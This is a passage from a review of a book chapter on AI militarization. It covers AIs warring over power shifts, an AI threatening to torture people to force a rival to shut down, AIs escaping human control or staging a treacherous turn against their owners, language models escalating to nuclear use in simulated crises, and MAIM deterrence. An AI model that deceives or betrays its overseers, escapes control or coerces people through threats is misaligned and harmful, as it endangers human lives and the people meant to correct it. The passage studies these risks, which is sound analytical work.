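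A shift in power can cause war even if both sides agree on their chances of winning. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are evenly matched today, but B is improving faster and will have a 90% chance of winning in a month. A can expect 0.4 if it fights now. In a month, B could expect 0.72 from war, which leaves at most 0.28 for A. B could promise A more, but would have little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. So A has a reason to attack now, and B, expecting this, has a reason to attack first.

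Goldstein lists self-improvement among the possible causes of such shifts, and notes that sudden ones may be the most dangerous. Such shifts seem the most likely cause of war between two AIs in the middle of a takeoff. Readable code would also help most in this case, because B could write its promise into its code. The promise would have to survive further self-improvement.

### Doomsday weapons and human hostages

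Turchin and Denkenberger also consider Doomsday weapons, which would destroy the world along with their owners. Two AIs might each threaten to set one off unless the other gives in. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to a game of chicken in which both drivers throw out their steering wheels to show they will never swerve.

If both threats are irrevocable and no outcome can satisfy both, catastrophe is inevitable, as Turchin and Denkenberger say. But in a game of chicken, a driver gains from throwing out the steering wheel only if the other driver still has one. Similarly, an AI that can see its rival's finished weapon has no reason to make a matching threat. The danger is greatest if the two AIs commit at the same time or in secret.

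In another scenario, a benevolent AI threatens to torture people unless its rival, which also cares about them, turns itself off. Carrying out the threat would be bad by the first AI's own standards. If the two have nearly the same goals, neither would lose much by letting the other win, so there is little reason to make the threat. The threat is more useful to an AI that cares less about people than its rival does. Caring about people would then make an AI easier to blackmail, unless it had a firm policy of ignoring such threats.

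### War in minutes

Nuclear weapons reduced the time needed for a global war to about half an hour, and Turchin and Denkenberger think a war between two military AIs could be faster still. The AIs might coexist stably for a long time, then begin answering each other's cyberattacks with stronger ones and become unstable within minutes or even milliseconds. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, which some researchers blame partly on high-frequency computer trading.

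The market recovered most of its losses within the hour. An automatic five-second pause in trading at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades. No similar authority could pause a war between two AIs or undo a missile strike. But only cyberattacks could happen in milliseconds, so people might have time to prevent other attacks, unless they had also given the AIs control of their other weapons.

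AI can also make a crisis more dangerous while people remain in charge. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current systems could speed up escalation, overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated conflicts. The models usually play national leaders, so these experiments do not show what an AI would do to protect itself. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated in some way, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons.

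Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found that nuclear use was common. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, before seeing the other's choice, both sides declared an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the declared intention. Their 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

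Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They reached all-out nuclear war three times, though in two of these cases a simulated accident had escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight concessions, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline.

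The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation, because the side that escalated further gained territory and could win by gaining enough of it. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let models make free-form moves and set their own goals. The models, playing two nuclear powers in a border dispute, avoided war even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used such weapons only when one side was instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and do not know which difference from Payne's design mattered.

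A much larger test had milder results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put variants of 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. The test used single multiple-choice questions with no opponent to respond, and it had no human answers for comparison.

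Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a simpler game, in which players repeatedly choose to attack or do nothing until somebody attacks or the game runs out. The best result for a player is to attack while the other does nothing, but both prefer peace to attacking each other. Four models played 320 games:

| Version | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
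| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players, known length | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% |

In these experiments, the goals and rules seem to matter at least as much as any general tendency towards aggression. This partly supports Turchin and Denkenberger, who trace militarization to goals that require victory. The effect of deadlines also fits their idea that a young AI is dangerous because it is short of time. But in Chupilkin's games, messages made war less common even though promises were not binding, so rivals may sometimes cooperate without proof of each other's intentions.

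Relying on such games for predictions would be a mistake. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that the games should not inform military planning or policy without an auditable safety case, and that today they should be used to find out how models fail.

### Striking first

A state falling behind may attack an AI project before it succeeds. Turchin and Denkenberger think that other countries could regard an AI able to take over the world much as they would a Doomsday machine, even if a private company were building it. They cite the chess champion Garry Kasparov for the rule that a side losing its advantage must attack. The weaker state might use cyberattacks or nuclear weapons against AI facilities, chip factories or scientists, and developers might work in secret for fear of such attacks.

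This is another shift in power, and it has precedents. Goldstein mentions Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But none of these targets had nuclear weapons yet, and only Israel attacked. An attack on an American or Chinese AI project would be far riskier, because the victim could respond with nuclear weapons.

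Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They have reason to do so whether they expect the state to control its AI or to lose control of it. A state that knows this should be deterred from trying. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear escalation ladders, data centres far from cities, and more transparency about what happens inside the data centres.

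*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the same incentive as the chapter but proposes a deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which works only if nobody has to carry it out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM itself risks military escalation. If AI projects become well protected against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack remains, and that would be dangerously unstable.

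The nuclear analogy has another weakness, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out in a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the destruction if it fails, and I is a fixed cost. If D is 100 and I is 1, the threshold is 102 when π is 50% and 910 when π is 10%. A secure ability to retaliate therefore makes a first strike much less attractive. In the model's race to artificial general intelligence, the loser cannot retaliate, and a player who waits does not make a global catastrophe any less likely. The prospect of destruction then gives neither side a reason to hold back.

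MAIM is meant to provide the missing punishment before anyone wins. For this to work, rivals must detect a dangerous project, judge how far along it is, and still have time to stop it. They might manage this if takeoff takes months. If it takes days, they would have to act before it began, on weaker evidence, and would be more likely to attack a harmless project.

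## Military projects, peaceful alternatives and the chapter's reception

Turchin and Denkenberger think the first AI to dominate the world will probably have its owners' help until it succeeds, and that those owners will probably be an army or people with a military mindset. They consider this more likely than a self-improving AI turning against its makers early, which many writers on AI risk expect.

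### Why a cooperative AI would improve faster

An AI that rebels early has to escape human control and improve itself at the same time. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that these tasks conflict. A program trying to escape should be small, agile and attentive to the outside world, but self-improvement requires a larger program and long periods of attention to its own workings. A rebellious AI also makes enemies of the people around it. An AI that works with its owners avoids that fight, and they can restart it if a faulty change makes it halt.

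If many teams are racing, those whose AI cooperates with them should move faster. Owners who want dominance will also help their AI gain as much power as possible, while those who use it for "exotic math problems" do little to increase its power in the outside world. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that the first such AIs will probably come from well-resourced militaries, perhaps in a rogue state. After an AI and its makers have taken over the world together, the AI could still turn against them, which is called a treacherous turn.

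Cooperation seems to offer a real advantage, since AI already speeds up AI research at companies whose staff direct it. But an AI that secretly planned to betray its owners would get the same help, so the owners cannot judge from a project's speed whether they can trust their AI.

The step from cooperative projects to military ones is weaker, because a company can get the chips, researchers and money that an AI's progress depends on by selling AI for ordinary purposes. The argument about enemies also counts against military projects. An AI that serves a state seeking dominance avoids a fight with its makers, but it alarms other states, some of which may attack the project.

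The law may be a better reason to expect military projects, though Turchin and Denkenberger do not use it as one. They say that a publicly declared attempt to build a system able to take over the world would be illegal within a nation state, and that admitting to such a plan could harm the reputation of even a benevolent project. A government, however, can keep its own project secret and exempt it from the law.

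### What armies might hand over to AI

Turchin and Denkenberger also expect armies to become more like AIs. As AI improves, armed forces will let it take over more of their work, including logistics, targeting and communication. They list five functions that an advanced military AI would probably have, and think each could fail catastrophically:

| Function | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Strategic planning | An AI that excels at games commands badly in a real war, or advises a government to strike now or lose forever |
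| Direct control of drones, ships, nuclear weapons and troops | A wrong command spreads through the whole system |
| Nuclear early warning, and a "dead hand" that retaliates even after a devastating attack | People find it harder to recognize a false alarm |
| Developing and manufacturing weapons | The AI succeeds too well, as the nuclear programme of the 1940s did when it led to thermonuclear bombs |
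| Cyberwar | An attack counts as an act of war, helps elect an unstable president or rewrites the goals of the enemy's AI |

None of these failures requires self-improvement, so this part of the chapter survives even if the militarization drive does not exist.

Another worry is the values that armies would give their AIs. If each side in a war built an AI to kill everyone on the other side, the two together would be equivalent to one built to kill all humans. This is logically correct, but armies seldom want to kill a whole enemy population. They usually want it to surrender, and an AI with that aim would have a reason to stop once the enemy surrendered.

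Militaries have wanted AI for a long time. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe the American Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which planned to spend $1 billion over ten years to achieve full machine intelligence. The initiative advanced the field but did not reach its goal. It is hard to reconcile with the chapter's claim that militaries have rarely invested in fundamental research. It also shows that military funding and an ambitious goal do not guarantee success.

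AI has worked better in logistics. During the first Gulf War, the United States planned transport with a program called DART, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA claimed that it had repaid 30 years of investment in AI. Maas and colleagues expect many near-term uses to be similarly mundane. They add that armies face extra obstacles when they buy from technology companies, such as export controls and the need for products more robust than those consumers demand.

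Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception to the forecast so far. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, note that public statements by nuclear-armed states indicate a shared preference for keeping AI out of launch decisions. These statements are not binding, and they do not rule out AI in early warning, where a false alarm could mislead the people deciding whether to launch.

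### Who would launch it first

Turchin and Denkenberger reason that progress in AI safety might attract dangerous people. A rational person, even one who likes risk, will wait to launch a self-improving AI until someone knows how to control it. Once a method of control exists, launching becomes attractive to anyone who wants world power. The first person to launch will probably be unusually fond of risk and power, and may do so before the AI is ready. If the AI shares its creator's values, it will share this fondness for risk and power.

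The chance that at least one team launches rises with the number of teams. If each of ten teams independently has a 5% chance of launching, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 teams it is about 92%. The least cautious team then decides for everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger add that this effect is likely only if there are many teams and most decline to launch.

So far, events have not followed this pattern. Leading companies already use AI to help build its successors, without waiting for anyone to solve alignment. Because several of them do this, the decision is weak evidence about any one company's leaders. Still, the argument supports one of the chapter's best points, that alignment with an owner does not make an AI safe for everyone else, since a perfectly obedient AI will help an owner who wants to rule the world.

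### The forecast and the events of 2026

When Turchin and Denkenberger wrote the chapter, they saw that companies and universities, not governments, were leading the race. They gave several reasons for this, including the decline of planned economies and the long "AI winters", periods in which interest in AI collapsed. In a 2017 survey of projects to build artificial general intelligence, Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, found little evidence of military ones. Turchin and Denkenberger nevertheless expected armies to seize on promising research, and thought governments might take over civilian projects once the military value of AI became clear, as happened at the start of the Manhattan Project.

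Companies still lead in late 2026. The strongest publicly known models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Secret military projects may exist, and, as Turchin and Denkenberger point out, the public might not learn of them for years. But a frontier project would be hard to hide, because it would need enormous numbers of chips and many of the researchers the companies employ.

Armed forces and spies use the companies' models instead. Dubber and Lazar report that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have confirmed that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units have used language models for tasks such as translating documents and processing stolen email. The Pentagon and its contractors had built Anthropic's model Claude into military information systems before a dispute arose over its terms of use.

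Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In March he formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

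The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2–1. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

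On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood when he wrote on 20 November.

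Some of this fits the forecast. The Pentagon wants the best commercial AI and wants to decide for itself how to use it. Its worry about Anthropic's influence also gives it a reason to seek closer control over future systems, perhaps by building its own.

But the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by removing Claude, while the Manhattan Project comparison would suggest taking the company over. The dispute was also about the terms on which an army may use a product. Neither side was trying to build a self-improving AI that would conquer the world, and Anthropic resisted some military uses of its AI. The chapter's forecast of growing military interest has held up much better than its forecast that military projects would lead.

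### Four alternatives

Turchin and Denkenberger end with four ways to avoid a violent takeover by AI. They explicitly describe a weakness only for the last, although other parts of the chapter suggest problems with the first three.

Turchin and Denkenberger first suggest not creating AI at all and enforcing that decision with global bans and restrictions. Since narrow AI was already common in 2018, they presumably mean advanced, self-improving AI. A ban would remove the danger if everyone obeyed it, but anyone who secretly broke it would gain the most when everyone else complied. States would therefore need reliable inspections and a credible response to violations. If that response included force, the ban could lead to some of the preventive attacks they warn about.

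Another possibility is an "AI nanny", an idea from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. This limited superintelligence, under international control, would not improve itself but would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI and help solve humanity's other problems. However, some people would not want to stop, so it would need the means to change their will without negotiation. It would meet much of the chapter's definition of militarization, although an international body would control it instead of a single state. Members of that body might disagree about what to forbid, and one might try to seize control. The nanny would also have to stay ahead of any illegal AI that did improve itself.

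People could instead create thousands or millions of AIs, so that none has an advantage over the others. Turchin and Denkenberger link this idea to OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement. But they warn that several superintelligent AIs could wage war, and they predict that many AIs would tend to settle into two camps, so the balance might not last. It would also depend on slow progress, since one AI that improved much faster than the others could overwhelm them.

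The remaining proposal is to build AIs that do not update their goals or create new subgoals. Turchin and Denkenberger admit that this is only a local solution, because other AIs could gain an advantage by ignoring the restriction. Taken literally, the restriction would also make an AI nearly useless, since even a robot that fetches coffee needs the subgoal of finding a cup.

A more practical version appears elsewhere in the same book, in a chapter where Eric Drexler suggests building powerful AI from fairly specialized components. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Yampolskiy's collection on his blog in December 2018, thought this was probably its most important chapter. He gives the example of Google Translate, whose goals cover only the sentence it is about to produce. An AI with goals limited to its immediate output has little reason to acquire power for later. McCluskey thinks it would be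 relatively easy to persuade researchers to stay with such systems as long as they remained competitive. Armies might be harder to persuade, since they would want AI for strategic planning, which requires looking far ahead.

### A peace treaty

The most extensive scholarly response to the chapter came in 2022, when two researchers adopted its definition of militarization, summarized its argument at length and proposed a Universal Global Peace Treaty. Member states would promise not to wage war on one another, including cyberwar and AI-assisted war, and would take complaints to the United Nations. The treaty would take effect once 40 states ratified it. A separate convention would ban cyberweapons and weapons that use artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

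The proposal addresses the danger that a state might use a superintelligence to conquer the world, and the danger that the superintelligence might decide to do so itself. For states, Turchin and Denkenberger draw on a study of why Britain and the United States ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Both acted partly from self-interest and partly from concern about their standing among "civilized" nations. Similar motives might lead states to sign a peace treaty, and less hostility between them would make a race less dangerous. But this treaty would require states not to fight at all, whereas the Geneva Conventions only limit how they fight. States still go to war with each other even though the UN Charter already restricts it.

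The treaty is less likely to restrain a superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger hope that a superintelligence would see the treaty as evidence that humanity wants peace, and that it might worry about its standing in the international community. An AI that cares what people want would probably have other evidence that they prefer peace, and one that does not care could ignore the treaty. Turchin and Denkenberger concede that there is probably little hope for much of humanity if the AI sees the world purely in terms of power. They also suggest, more plausibly, that a peaceful world would give an AI less reason to fear attack.

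They also write that the chapter "establish[es]" the risk of an AI becoming optimized for war and then waging it. This is too strong unless they mean only that it could happen. Turchin and Denkenberger argue verbally, without formally modeling the militarization drive or estimating its probability. The summary also describes a superintelligence's independence as almost inevitable, whatever controls its makers use, but the chapter's case for military projects depends on the AI cooperating with its owners, at least until they have won.

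Turchin and Denkenberger say little about how a civilian AI would acquire military values. The two scholars who proposed the treaty strengthen the chapter on this point by suggesting that politicians could order programmers to alter a safe AI to serve national aims. A hasty change might leave the AI with conflicting goals and a reason to distrust the people who made it.

### Reviews and later research

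The chapter attracted little attention when it appeared. Häggström (2018), who had contributed a chapter to the same book, praised the book in *An essential collection on AI safety and security* but called its quality uneven. He did not mention Turchin and Denkenberger's chapter. A long survey of the year's AI safety research mentioned the book but did not discuss their chapter.

Two reviewers commented on the chapter. One, writing on LessWrong after reading the whole book, said that the chapter had made them reconsider the importance of military AI, and that progress on alignment was not enough. The other, McCluskey, described it as a discussion of arms races and called its basic ideas "good reminders of some things that could go wrong", but was put off by "sloppy writing" such as the phrase "infinitely stronger". The chapter's errors support his complaint, since it gives wrong dates for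 the telephone patents and the Moon landing and miscounts five kinds of enemy as four.

Later research on military AI has mostly addressed different questions. Maas and colleagues found that, with a few exceptions, researchers who study global catastrophes had paid little attention to how military uses of AI could cause one. They ask whether existing or near-term systems could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world. They leave out artificial general intelligence, though they say its risks could be especially significant in a military context. They think autonomous weapons are unlikely to kill that many people soon, given their cost and the number that armies could produce. They are more worried about AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons, and outline six scenarios in which it could make nuclear escalation more likely.

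Dubber and Lazar are concerned with autonomous military agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks. Unlike a rogue drone, which eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, a rogue program can copy itself and keep going. States have reason to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives a state power over its enemy. A small country might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its government, much like the "dead hand" in the chapter's list of functions.

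A military task and a failure of control would be enough for such an agent to cause a catastrophe, even if it were not superintelligent and had no goal of ruling the world. In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They recommend keeping the technology away from rogue actors, developing defences against it, and maintaining non-digital backups for essential services.
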